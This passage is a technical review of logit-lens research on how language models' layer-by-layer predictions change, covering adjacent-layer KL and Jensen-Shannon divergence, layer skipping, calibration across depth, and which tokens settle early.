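The text itself has an estimated entropy of 0.71 bits per byte. Compared with that, a divergence of 0.1 is small, about what changing the random seed produces, and 10 is very large. Neighbouring layers typically differ more than the final outputs of two randomly chosen models. The mean divergence between neighbouring layers is 8.1, far above the median, so a minority of layer pairs with very large divergences accounts for much of the total.

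For one base model from each family, the paper lists three of the 31 steps between layers, in bits per byte:

| Model | Layer 1 to 2 | Layer 16 to 17 | Layer 31 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

In all three models, the divergence is larger at the middle step than at the first. Llama-3's divergence is smallest at the last step, while Mistral's is largest there. The standard errors are at most 0.78, so the choice of passages can't explain these differences. Even the lowest value, 0.61, is about five times the typical difference between random seeds.

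In Llama-2, the peaks of the full curve occur at the layers where an earlier translation study found a sharp drop in the entropy of the decoded distributions. The peaks may therefore mark where the prediction concentrates on a few tokens.

Kishino and colleagues warn that the logits from shallow layers are noisy and suggest using a tuned lens, though few trained ones are available. The estimate is also weaker in these layers because it works best on passages typical of what both "models" would generate, and the first few layers, read through the logit lens, would generate text nothing like the Pile.

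### A model with narrow middle layers

*Variable-Width Transformers* compares two text-only models with 40 layers and about 2 billion parameters each, both trained on 100 billion tokens. Every layer of one model works on vectors of 1,600 numbers. The other model starts wider, narrows to 480 at layer 30 and widens again towards the end. The paper applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to each layer's output, then computes the KL divergence between adjacent layers' predictions, averaged over both directions. It plots the results as curves, probably computed on the WikiText-2 validation set of about 253,000 tokens, which it uses for its other analyses of these models.

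The narrow-waisted model's decoded distribution changes more slowly through the middle layers than the constant-width model's. It also has lower entropy and gives the actual next token a higher probability through much of the early and middle network. In the final layers it changes rapidly again, as the probability concentrates on that token. Even more of the constant-width model's sharpening happens in the final layers, where its entropy falls faster.

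The design probably explains part of the slower change. Layer 30 can write to only 480 of the 1,600 dimensions that the unembedding reads, and the model copies the others forward unchanged, so the layer has less scope to alter the logits, whatever it has learned. The slower change does not seem to hurt prediction, since the narrow-waisted model ends up with a slightly lower loss (2.726 against 2.751). But a single pair of models can't show that slow change in the middle is an advantage in general.

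### Image descriptions in LLaVA-1.5

The clearest division into stages comes from LLaVA-1.5, a model that can describe images. It converts an image into vectors and feeds them, together with a written prompt, to Vicuna-1.5, a language model with 32 layers. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the JSD between neighbouring layers at each token as the model described images from the AMBER and MSCOCO collections.

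(Their formula for the decoded distribution has no normalisation step. Without one, the short vectors of the early layers would give almost uniform distributions that hardly differ from each other. The high early values they found suggest that they did normalise.)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is high in the shallow layers and drops quickly to near zero around layer 18. For many tokens it stays there until the output. For others, such as "boy" and "standing", it jumps again in deep layers that Wang and colleagues call mutation layers. They associate these jumps with words that carry the content of the description, while punctuation and other easy tokens tend to stay stable.

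The high divergence in the first half reflects large differences between the decoded distributions, not steady progress towards the final output. The probability of the final output token stays near zero until around layer 20 and then rises steeply.

These findings come from selected examples. The published JSD curves show the tokens of one description, of AMBER image 24, and there is no average over the two collections. Li and colleagues measured the JSD between neighbouring layers in the same model for a single token. They chose the word "people" because the model had made it up in its caption for a picture of a bus. The JSD was low from layer 24 to 27 and rose sharply around layer 28. The late jump therefore occurs with more than one image, but neither study establishes how often.

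### Skipping the quiet layers

If the layers after the drop hardly change the prediction, the model might do without them. Wang and colleagues tried this by passing the hidden state directly from an earlier layer to a later one, so that the layers in between did not run. They compared three versions:

| Condition | What the model skips | Effect on the description |
|---|---|---|
| skip.1 | From the drop to the late jumps | Nearly the same meaning, some different wording |
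| skip.2 | Only the layers with the late jumps | Most of the meaning kept, some errors corrected |
| skip.3 | From the drop to the last five layers | Little resemblance to the original, more errors |

Even the invented details of the original descriptions reappeared with skip.1, but some of them changed with skip.2. For example, "toothbrush" became "food" and "standing" became "playing", which both match the image better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the layers with low divergence might be candidates for model compression, and that the layers where divergence jumps late sometimes introduce errors.

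The third condition shows that a layer with low divergence can still be necessary. If the jump starts between layers 18 and 20 and the last five layers still run, skip.3 leaves out only seven to nine layers, most of which have a JSD near zero at most tokens. Yet the description becomes incoherent. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that processing continues more slowly after the divergence drops.

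Small steps could be enough to explain the result. A JSD of 0.01 is hard to tell from zero on an axis that runs up to 0.69 nats, but a single step of that size can move about 14% of the probability, and seven in the same direction can raise a token from 10% to 90%. The skipped layers may also prepare information that doesn't show up in the lens's predictions, or the last layers may work poorly on a state that has skipped so much processing. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

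It also consists of a few sample descriptions, without a count of errors over a larger set. The corrections under skip.2 could be selected examples, and the description could have stayed the same or got worse in many other cases.

### Why the curves differ

The effect of the formula is clearest in the first layers. Wang and colleagues found high JSD between early layers in LLaVA-1.5, whose language model, Vicuna-1.5, is a fine-tuned Llama-2 and so nearly the same network as one of the families Kishino and colleagues compared. In Kishino and colleagues' table, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 of Llama-2-7B has the lowest value. Both results can be true if early layers replace one poor prediction with another. When 0.9 of the probability moves from one wrong token to another, the JSD is 0.62 nats, close to its maximum, but the log-likelihood of the real text may not change at all.

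JSD and KL also weight large steps differently. In a two-token vocabulary, suppose one layer raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 and another raises it from one in a billion to 0.9. The adjacent-layer KL is 5.9 nats in the first case and 18.3 in the second, while the JSD is nearly the same, at 0.52 and 0.53. A stretch of layers can therefore have a sharp peak in KL but look flat in JSD. The peak at layers 16 to 17 in Llama-3 is thus compatible with the high values that Wang and colleagues found up to layer 18.

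No single curve describes transformers in general, even when the formula is the same. Kishino and colleagues applied one estimate to the same passages in all their models, and the three base models still have different profiles. From the middle step to the last, the value falls by more than 90% in Llama-3 and rises by half in Mistral. All three base models have 32 layers, so the number of layers doesn't explain the difference either.

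Averaging over tokens matters most near the last layer, where it can hide large jumps in individual tokens. If one token in ten had a late jump with a JSD of 0.4, and the jumps were spread evenly over five layers, they would raise the average curve by only 0.008 in each layer, which is practically invisible. Curves for single tokens show such jumps clearly, but not how common they are. The rapid change at the end in *Variable-Width Transformers* is visible in the curve for the whole model, so it must involve either many tokens or very large changes in a few.

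A curve of divergences also leaves out the direction of each change. Two successive layers with equal values may change the prediction in the same direction, or the second may undo the first's change. In *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, Jung and Jung (2026) therefore treat the change in logits from each layer to the next as a vector and measure, among other things, how much its direction turns. Across six languages and five language tasks, they found consistent patterns over depth that single-number measures often obscured.

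### Does the pattern need an image?

Wang and colleagues state that their stages occur only in models that process images, not in language models with pure text input. Their evidence is one question, "Who was the first Indian to win an academic award?", which they put to a model they call "LLaMA-1.5". No LLaMA release has that name, so it isn't clear whether they used LLaVA-1.5 without an image or a different model. They saw no clear stages and no sudden late jumps. Function words hardly changed between layers, while names and dates changed considerably all the way to the output.

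All the models in the other two studies received only text, and their average divergence between adjacent layers varies strongly with depth, so it is wrong to claim that text-only models in general have no distinct stages. In Llama-3-8B, the divergence at the middle step is 13 times that at the last step. The narrow-waisted model changes slowly in the middle and rapidly at the end. In Csordás and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B, also on text alone, the intermediate predictions start to approach the final output only around the middle of the network.

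A JSD that stays near zero after the middle layers, except for jumps at some tokens, could still be typical of image descriptions and rare in text. These averages don't test this narrower claim, because none of them uses JSD at single tokens.

*DoLa* (2023) measured JSD in a text-only model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,250 examples from a dataset in which names are marked, but it compared each layer with the final output instead of with the adjacent layer. For each token, it recorded which layer's distribution was furthest from the output. This was layer 0 in 76% of cases when the next token was not part of a name, but in only 36% when it was, and for names it was a higher layer in more than half of cases. When a higher layer is furthest from the output, the prediction must still change a lot in the layers after it. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw at names and dates in their one example,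 but it also resembles the late changes they describe as specific to images, so the difference between text and images may be one of degree.

The comparison is also confounded, because a factual question and a request to describe a picture lead to different kinds of answers, and the words themselves might cause the difference. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is the additional training on images and text, which requires the model to stick to what the image shows. If so, the pattern might appear in LLaVA-1.5 even without an image. One could test this by running the same descriptions, token by token, through LLaVA-1.5 with the image, LLaVA-1.5 without it, and the original Vicuna-1.5, then comparing the average JSD at each layer and the share of tokens with a late jump.

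## Stability and confidence

It is tempting to trust a prediction more once it has stopped changing from layer to layer. But a prediction can be confident, stable or correct, and these are three different properties. It is confident if its entropy is low, stable if the adjacent-layer KL is low, and correct if its top token is the right answer. The first two occur in all four combinations:

| | Before and after the layer | Entropy, nats | Adjacent-layer KL, nats |
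|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and stable | "Rome" goes from 98% to 98.5%, "Paris" has the rest | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Confident but changing | 90% for "Paris" becomes 90% for "Rome" | 0.33 → 0.33 | 1.76 |
| Unconfident but stable | Ten numbers keep 10% each | 2.30 → 2.30 | 0 |
| Unconfident and changing | Ten cities share 99%, then ten numbers do | 2.36 → 2.36 | 4.50 |

(In the last row, the vocabulary has only these twenty words, and the other ten always share the remaining 1%.)

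The third row is a good prediction after "I am thinking of a number from one to ten. It is". But a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens that passes through several layers unchanged also has a KL of zero, even though the lens has not yet produced a prediction. Entropy distinguishes the two cases (2.3 nats against 10.8).

Any of the four can end in a right or a wrong answer. After "The capital of Australia is", a model could give "Sydney" a probability of 98% from the middle layers to the last. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* reports real examples of confident errors. Three models judged whether news articles were real or fake, first in the original wording and then in versions that made fake articles sound like CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones like tabloids. On one collection, LLaMA-3-8B classified 87% of the originals correctly but only 37% of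 the most damaging set of rewrites, where guessing would give 50%. Its confidence in the upper layers stayed near 0.95. Across all nine combinations of model and collection, the most damaging set reduced accuracy to between 31% and 41%.

### Growing confidence counts as change

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0). A layer that doubles them to (4, 2, 0) leaves the ranking intact, but raises the top token from 66.5% to 86.7%. The adjacent-layer KL is

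0.867 · ln(0.867/0.665) + 0.117 · ln(0.117/0.245) + 0.016 · ln(0.016/0.090) ≈ 0.12 nats

So KL registers growing confidence as change, even though the model would give the same answer. If later layers keep doubling the logits, the cost soon drops:

| Logits | Top token | Entropy, nats | KL from the row above, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 0.83 | |
| (4, 2, 0) | 86.7% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
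| (8, 4, 0) | 98.2% | 0.09 | 0.087 |
| (16, 8, 0) | 99.97% | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| (32, 16, 0) | 99.99999% | 0.000002 | 0.0003 |

The first doubling widens the gap between the two leading logits by only 1, compared with 8 for the last, but it produces about 350 times as much KL divergence. The last doubling changes the distribution very little because the leading token already has nearly all the probability.

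The "half a variance" approximation shows the same pattern. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, changing the gap between their logits by 1 produces a divergence of about p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.125 nats at an even split and 0.0005 nats at 99.9%. The divergence is still large if a confident prediction reverses. Starting from 99.9%, strengthening the leading token by any amount produces at most 0.001 nats, but moving the 99.9% to the other token produces 6.9 nats.

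Gradual sharpening is also easy to miss, because the KL at each layer can be small even when the changes add up to a large one. If a layer multiplies all logits by 1 + ε, the entropy falls by about εV, where V is now the variance of the logits, while the KL is only about ε²V/2. Scaling the logits (2, 1, 0) up by 10% lowers the entropy by 0.043 nats and gives a KL of 0.002.

The relation reverses where the prediction first takes shape. For a layer that starts from a uniform distribution over N tokens,

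KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) = ln N − H(p_{l+1})

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a jump from a uniform distribution to a confident prediction with an entropy of 0.1 nats gives a KL divergence of 10.7 nats, while a jump to a vague prediction with an entropy of 4 nats gives only 6.8. Confident predictions therefore have higher KL in such jumps, but near the end of the network they tend to have low KL. An average over all layers mixes the two effects, which could cancel out.

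### A settled answer with unsettled confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

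Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to compute accuracy and calibration error after every layer. They mainly tested Phi-2 on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. Accuracy stays near 25%, the level of random guessing, until about layer 22 and levels off around layer 26. Calibration error keeps rising until about layer 28, then falls towards the last layer. The model therefore first becomes overconfident and then becomes better calibrated, while its accuracy changes little. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B show a similar pattern. The pattern is clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rises gradually, which makes the two phases hard to separate.

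Joshi and colleagues compared each layer with the correct answers, and measured neither the divergence between neighbouring layers nor the distance to the final output. But the distributions must differ from layer to layer for the calibration error to change, so adjacent-layer KL can't be zero throughout these last layers. (Level accuracy also doesn't prove that every answer stays the same. Some could change from wrong to right while as many change from right to wrong.)

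They also found a direction in Phi-2's residual stream that affects confidence far more than the choice of answer. To get it, they averaged the directions in which the last three layers move the state. Adding a small amount of it during a run lowered the calibration error without harming accuracy, both on other parts of MMLU and on a different dataset. The same direction did not work in Mistral or Llama-2.

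An answer that looks settled can also switch later. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B prompts in which the labels of the worked examples bias the model against the right answer. From layer 9 to layer 11, the logit lens decodes the right answer almost 100% of the time. By layer 14 this falls to 0%, compared with 49% in the control condition. To check that this wasn't an artefact of the lens, the study swapped hidden states between the two conditions. Swapping them at the five most influential layers (14, 9, 15, 7 and 10) recovered 89% of the gap.

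*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) tested several Pythia models, Llama-2-7B and three older models on prompts whose examples had wrong or random labels. Reading the answer from an earlier layer gave better accuracy, averaged over 14 tasks, than running the whole network. In such cases, a late change in the prediction often replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### Do wrong answers settle later?

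If changing predictions were a sign of doubt, wrong answers should settle in later layers than right ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with five Llama and Mistral models on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They read each layer with a tuned lens and computed probabilities over the answer letters alone. For each question, they recorded the commitment layer, after which the top answer no longer changes.

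The probability of the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but wrong answers then levelled off at a somewhat lower probability. Being wrong correlated only weakly with committing late. Of the 85 correlations Kim and colleagues list, 58 (68%) are below 0.300 and 81 (95%) are positive, although they report these shares as 80% and 97%. The highest correlation is 0.484, so even in that case the commitment layer accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in correctness.

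Late commitment may be a better warning of a wrong answer on tasks that a model is good at. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the extra delay in committing to wrong answers was larger on the datasets where the model was more accurate. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the two larger models showed no clear trend.

The commitment layer depends on agreement with the final answer, so these results don't directly test adjacent-layer KL. A switch between two nearly tied answers changes the commitment layer but produces almost no KL, whereas a later rise in the winner's probability from 51% to 99% produces 0.62 nats without changing the commitment layer. Kim and colleagues also treat every wrong answer as uncertain, and the fake-news example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

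Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) reported older evidence for a link in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*. They gave the largest GPT-2 330 English idioms, each without its last word. For each layer they computed −ln p_l(ŷ), where ŷ is the token the model finally chooses. This measures the layer's distance from a prediction that puts all its probability on ŷ, rather than from the model's actual final distribution, so it stays above zero at the last layer unless the model is completely certain.

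At the last layer, the value averages 0.43 for correct completions, which corresponds to a probability of about 65%, and 1.91 for wrong ones, or about 15%. It separates the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.92. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong completion gets a higher value than a randomly chosen correct one; guessing would give 0.5.)

Brothers and colleagues conclude that both the rate and the degree of convergence indicate how certain the model is. Their AUC supports only part of this because it uses only the last layer, where the measure is the negative log probability of the top token. This value reflects the model's confidence but not how the model reached its prediction. Many of the idioms also gave only a word or two as a clue, so when the model was wrong, often nobody could have guessed the right completion with confidence.

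Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) argue in *HyperLens* that the logit lens is too coarse to show differences between easy and hard tasks. They pass the hidden state from a middle layer through the last one, three or five layers of the model before applying the unembedding, which generally raises the measured confidence. They define confidence at each layer as the total probability of the K most likely tokens, averaged over the generated text. Their "refinement area" is the sum of 1 minus this confidence over the later layers, so a large area means the model stays unconfident for a long time.

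Lu and colleagues compared an easy and a hard dataset in each of four domains, using eight models and mostly 100 samples per dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, the area was 1.78 on easy programming tasks and 3.05 on hard ones, and hard tasks also had the larger area in nearly all other cases. The reported differences are somewhat inflated because, for each model, they report results with the number of extra layers that best separated easy from hard tasks. The largest difference was 2.0 with extra layers and 1.1 with the plain logit lens.

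This area measures confidence at each layer, without comparing the layer to its neighbour or to the final output. It can even be large when predictions are stable and small when they change. If a nearly uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens persists for ten layers, it adds almost 10 to the area, although the KL between those layers is zero. A switch from a confident "Paris" to a confident "Rome" adds very little.

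Low refinement area doesn't imply correctness either. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on datasets from the same four domains, and accuracy fell in nearly every comparison; for Llama-3-8B on easy mathematics it went from 52% to 24%. Yet its confidence across the layers was now higher. (For Qwen2.5-7B the area per token went up in mathematics and programming, but its answers became so much shorter that the total over a whole answer still fell.)

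### Agreement with the final answer

"Internal consistency" is the share of earlier layers whose top answer is the same as the final one:

IC = (number of layers l < L whose top answer equals the final answer) / (L − 1)

In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed internal consistency as a measure of confidence that needs no training. Like top-token agreement with the output, it can miss changes between adjacent layers. Suppose the last layer of a 32-layer model predicts "True". If the first 16 layers predict "False" and the rest "True", 15 of the 31 earlier layers match the last, so the consistency is 15/31, and the prediction changes once. If the prediction alternates from layer to layer, the consistency is still 15/31, but the prediction changes 31 times.

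Xie and colleagues tested four models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families on four sets of true-or-false questions. On one set, the next-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B assigned "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question. To correct for this kind of bias, they first balanced the two answers separately for each layer.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, wrong answers tended to have lower consistency than correct ones. But writing out the reasoning also lowered consistency overall, even though it improved accuracy. Choosing the type of prompt with higher consistency would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one.

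The more demanding test is whether internal consistency helps beyond what the final layer already provides. Xie and colleagues sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and chose the answer by vote. They weighted the votes equally, in proportion to the top token's lead over the runner-up in the final layer, or in proportion to internal consistency. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets, first for step-by-step reasoning and then for a prompt that splits the problem into simpler questions.

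| Model | Equal votes | Final-layer lead | Internal consistency | Consistency with trained layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.8 / 69.8 | 62.2 / 70.3 | 62.4 / 71.0 | 63.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 / 79.1 | 69.9 / 79.6 | 70.6 / 79.4 | 71.2 / 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 78.4 | 74.9 / 79.2 | 76.1 / 79.1 | 76.8 / 81.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.6 / 83.1 | 80.1 / 83.6 | 80.6 / 83.2 | 81.1 / 84.4 |

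Plain internal consistency beats the final-layer lead in five of the eight comparisons, by at most 1.2 points, and loses the other three by up to 0.4. With trained layer weights, it wins all eight by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Training the weights required 500 labelled examples per dataset, while the final-layer lead had no such training, so part of the advantage may come from the labels. However, weights trained on one dataset worked almost as well on the others, which suggests that some layers are more informative than others.

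### Does adjacent-layer KL add anything to final entropy?

In principle, changes between layers can provide information about confidence that final entropy does not, because two predictions may reach the same final distribution after very different changes. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) argues for using these differences. A prediction that the model refined slowly over the second half of its layers may deserve more trust than one that changed drastically in the last few, even if the final distributions are identical.

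They tested the idea on three Llama models that called external software tools, using 1,500 examples for training and 750 for the final test. At each layer they decoded a complete text and scored its similarity to the final output, so they too compared each layer with the end rather than with its neighbor. A classifier then combined these scores with the model's own confidence to estimate whether the tool call was correct. In early trials, comparing probability distributions instead of texts had worked significantly worse, which is not encouraging for KL.

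The layers added useful information when a wrong decision was penalized as much as a right one was rewarded. In that setting, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) using all the features led to better decisions than recalibrated final confidence in all three models. When the penalty for mistakes was small, there was no significant difference.

The gain from adding the similarities depends heavily on the classifier, though. Final confidence was the most important single feature, and logistic regression did about as well with it alone as with the similarities added. The random forest did extremely poorly with confidence alone. An added feature can therefore look valuable merely because the classifier uses confidence poorly.

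Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, came closer to comparing adjacent layers by computing the JSD between the decoded distributions just before and after each layer's MLP, which is part of the step from one layer to the next. A random forest used these values to predict whether each of six models had answered TriviaQA questions correctly, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77. On MMLU the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

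In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues used the entropy of each layer's decoded distribution, along with the rank and probability of the token the model produced, as features for a classifier. The most important features came from the final layer, but a classifier that saw only the earlier layers did better than one that saw only the last. This is weak evidence that the earlier layers contain extra information, because they supply about thirty times as many features and the layer before last already contains much of what the last one does. The relevant measure is how much the earlier layers improve a classifier that also has the final layer.

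*LayerLens* also leaves open whether stability across layers adds information beyond final confidence. It scores each token by how steadily, how early and how lastingly it rises in the ranking across layers. On 32,453 tokens, this score reaches an AUC of 0.815 for detecting errors, against 0.778 for the final probability, but it could do so just by measuring final confidence a little better. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) combines final entropy and the top token's probability with the divergence of every earlier layer from the output. That divergence, KL(p_l ‖ p_L), compares each layer with the final one rather than with the adjacent one.

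None of these studies tests whether adding adjacent-layer KL to final-layer entropy improves error prediction. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) separates output measures, such as final-layer entropy, from processing measures, such as entropy summed over all layers or the layer where entropy falls most. A test could use this distinction by first predicting errors from output measures alone, then adding adjacent-layer KL as a processing measure and checking whether predictions improve on new questions.

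The first predictor has to be as good as possible. Entropy alone is too weak a baseline, because other output measures may contain the same information that KL divergence adds to it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses six output measures for whole answers, including the highest entropy at any token, the lowest probability of any top token and the top token's average lead over the runner-up. For one-token answers, the entropy, the top token's probability, its lead and perhaps a few more of the leading probabilities would be enough.

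Adjacent-layer KL should then be included as a separate value for each layer, since its relation to confidence can change sign with depth. A third predictor should use KL to the final layer instead, to test whether comparing adjacent layers matters or whether any information about earlier layers would help as much.

Adding features can improve a predictor by chance, so one would also shuffle the KL values among questions with nearly the same final entropy. If the shuffled values help as much as the real ones, KL adds nothing beyond final entropy. A simpler check is to take only answers with a final entropy in a narrow range, such as 0.4 to 0.5 nats, and test whether predictions changed more between layers for the wrong answers than for the right ones. The results on TriviaQA and MMLU are a reason to repeat these checks on several kinds of questions. If the advantage of KL disappears, final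 entropy is the better choice because it can be computed from the model's normal output, whereas adjacent-layer KL needs an extra multiplication by the unembedding matrix after every layer.

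## Which tokens settle early and which keep changing

At each position in a text, the model reads one token and predicts the next. For example, at the end of "The Colosseum is in the city of", it reads "of" and predicts "Rome". "Commas settle early" could therefore mean that predictions settle early where the model reads a comma or where it predicts one. The distinction matters because the word after a comma can be hard to predict, even though the comma itself is often easy.

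Both tokens also belong to classes, such as punctuation, function words (grammatical words like "of" and "the"), names and numbers. Some studies track the model's final choice as "the predicted token", while others track the token that actually comes next in the text. These are different tokens whenever the model is wrong.

### The token being read

In the addendum to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist looked at how well each position's input token can still be decoded from GPT-2's later layers. The plots show KL(input ‖ p_l) and the input token's rank after each layer. Because the lens decodes GPT-2's bare embedding as the input token, this divergence is roughly −ln p_l(input token).

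The word "plasma" stayed strikingly readable where it first appeared, long before the model had to copy it. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can retrieve them. But "G" and "PT", the two halves of the first "GPT" in the other test passage, were much less readable even though the model had no earlier copy to use, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

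Three commas in that passage also followed very different paths. All three start from the same token embedding, so the differences must come from their positions (GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position) and from the context that attention adds. A token's identity therefore doesn't determine its path through the layers, though the evidence here is limited to plots of two short passages.

These results are also weak evidence about adjacent-layer KL. A "well preserved" token here can rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. Its probability is then usually tiny, so the rest of the predicted distribution can change completely between layers while the token's rank stays the same.

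The token being read affects the prediction mostly through what can follow it. *Information from coincidences* (2026) grouped the positions of one generated text by part of speech and measured how strongly several "priors" agreed on the next token. Agreement was high at particles, prepositions, punctuation, conjunctions and pronouns, and low at content words such as nouns and verbs. Auxiliary verbs such as "has" are also function words, but agreement was lowest there because the word after them depends on a lot of context. The paper concludes that its measure tracks how predictable the next token is rather than grammatical class. It compares priors instead of layers, but the same could easily be true of layers.

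### The token being predicted

Using 100,000 text openings from Wikipedia, Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a tuned lens ranks the model's final top token first at each position. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached first place around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The order was similar when they recorded the layer after which the token stays first.

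Adjacent-layer KL isn't necessarily low once the top token has settled, because it also reflects changes in that token's probability. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) shows this pattern in GPT-2's predictions for a sentence containing "figure in the field of". The words "in" and "of" become the top tokens at an early layer and stay on top, but their probabilities keep rising to nearly 100%.

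Wang and colleagues examine an image description by LLaVA-1.5. They contrast stable punctuation with words whose probabilities change abruptly in late layers, such as "boy" and "standing". But the stable tokens also include "image", which the model could copy from the prompt "Please describe this image in detail", and the late-changing words include the function words "in" and "he". Wang and colleagues describe the stable tokens as easy to predict and the others as carrying important information, so their division isn't really grammatical.

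Another single example comes from *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which plots the JSD between each layer and the final one for an answer by GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model with 36 layers. Words like "and" and "is" came close to the final distribution early, as did "boxed", part of the standard formatting for answers. Tokens after "+" and "=" and answers such as "13" settled only in the deeper layers. But once "13" had appeared, the model could copy it, and later occurrences settled in earlier layers.

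In *DoLa*'s comparison with the final output, predictions of names kept changing until later layers than other predictions did. But Bu, Zou and colleagues report in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* that names and common phrases often emerge early and with high confidence. In their example, a sentence that begins with "Puerto Rico", "Rico" is the top token from one of the first layers on.

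The two results are compatible if names are hard to predict mainly at the start. Gupta and colleagues asked factual questions and analyzed only the correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer, such as "New York City", became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict after "New York". An average for "names" therefore depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits them into, and on whether a study counts every token or only the first.

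### What LayerLens measured

*LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, reports a gap of 5.9 layers between the easiest and hardest parts of speech. The project applies the plain logit lens and records the rank of the actual next word at each layer. A word counts as "saturated" at the first layer from which this rank stays unchanged for five consecutive layers. The main model is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and GPT-2 serves as a comparison. The corpus has 2,500 sentences, 500 each from news, biomedical research, children's stories, tweets and program code, which is analysed separately.

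Conjunctions saturate at layer 21.9 on average, determiners and prepositions at around 25, nouns and verbs at around 27, and proper nouns at 27.9. The order is much the same in all four kinds of ordinary text and for short and long sentences.

The proper-noun average of 27.9 is close to 28 because LayerLens assigns every word that never saturates to the final layer, layer 28. A run of five layers must start by layer 24, so any word that does saturate is counted there or earlier. An average of 27.9 therefore means that fewer than 4% of the proper nouns counted can have saturated. The 5.9-layer difference mostly reflects how many words ever meet the rule, and only partly when they meet it.

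The rule is also much easier to meet when the model predicts the word correctly. A word can stay at rank 1 for many layers, but one at rank 3,000 can move when a nearby word's probability changes slightly, even if the adjacent-layer KL is practically zero. In 81.4% of cases, verbs were not the top token at any layer, compared with 32.6% for determiners, so verbs would saturate late under this rule even if their predictions were as stable as those for determiners. For words made of several tokens, LayerLens uses the worst-ranked token at each layer, which makes long names saturate even later.

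*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) defines the saturation layer as the one after which the model's top token stays the same until the output. A wrong prediction can therefore saturate as early as a correct one.

LayerLens also reports that 86.1% of words with a "late rise" are wrong. These are words that stay far down the ranking for most of the network and climb sharply only in the last quarter of the layers. They make up 6,017 of 36,323 tokens, a total that includes the code. The scoring is lenient: a prediction counts as correct if it is a synonym of the real word according to the dictionary WordNet or if its embedding is similar enough. (In Qwen3's embeddings, opposites turned out to be more similar than synonyms, so the second criterion is unreliable.)

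Much of this 86.1% error rate follows from how the group is defined, since a word that is still far from the top after three quarters of the layers has few layers left to get there. The comparison between groups uses a different score, the share of cases where the real next word was the top token in at least one layer. This was 27.8% for the late risers, 47.4% for the words that rose smoothly and early, and 41.5% for the rest. Identifying a late riser also requires knowing the real next word. The error rate is therefore no reason to distrust a model when its own top token emerges late. Whether such predictions are less reliable would need a separate test.

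### Frequent words as default guesses

Adjacent layers can agree without having used the context. Suppose the states after two early layers contain nothing useful about the text. A tuned lens trains every layer's map to match the model's outputs, so both maps would learn to give each token its average probability in those outputs across all positions. The KL divergence between the two layers would then be zero at every position, and the prediction would look as stable after "The Colosseum is in the city of" as after "Once upon a".

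Gupta and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text and about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, but over 75% of its top predictions after the first layer. The model replaces about 80% of these early predictions by the last layer. It almost always replaces the first layer's top token when that token is outside the thousand most frequent.

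This makes frequent words appear to settle early for reasons unrelated to how the model processes them. If the default guess were always "the", every position where the model finally predicts "the" would count as settled from the first layer. But early guesses do seem to use some context, since about 20% of those from the top ten tokens remain the final prediction. If the ten tokens were equally common among the final predictions, a guess that ignored the text would be right only about 3% of the time, though always guessing the most common one would do somewhat better if their frequencies differed.

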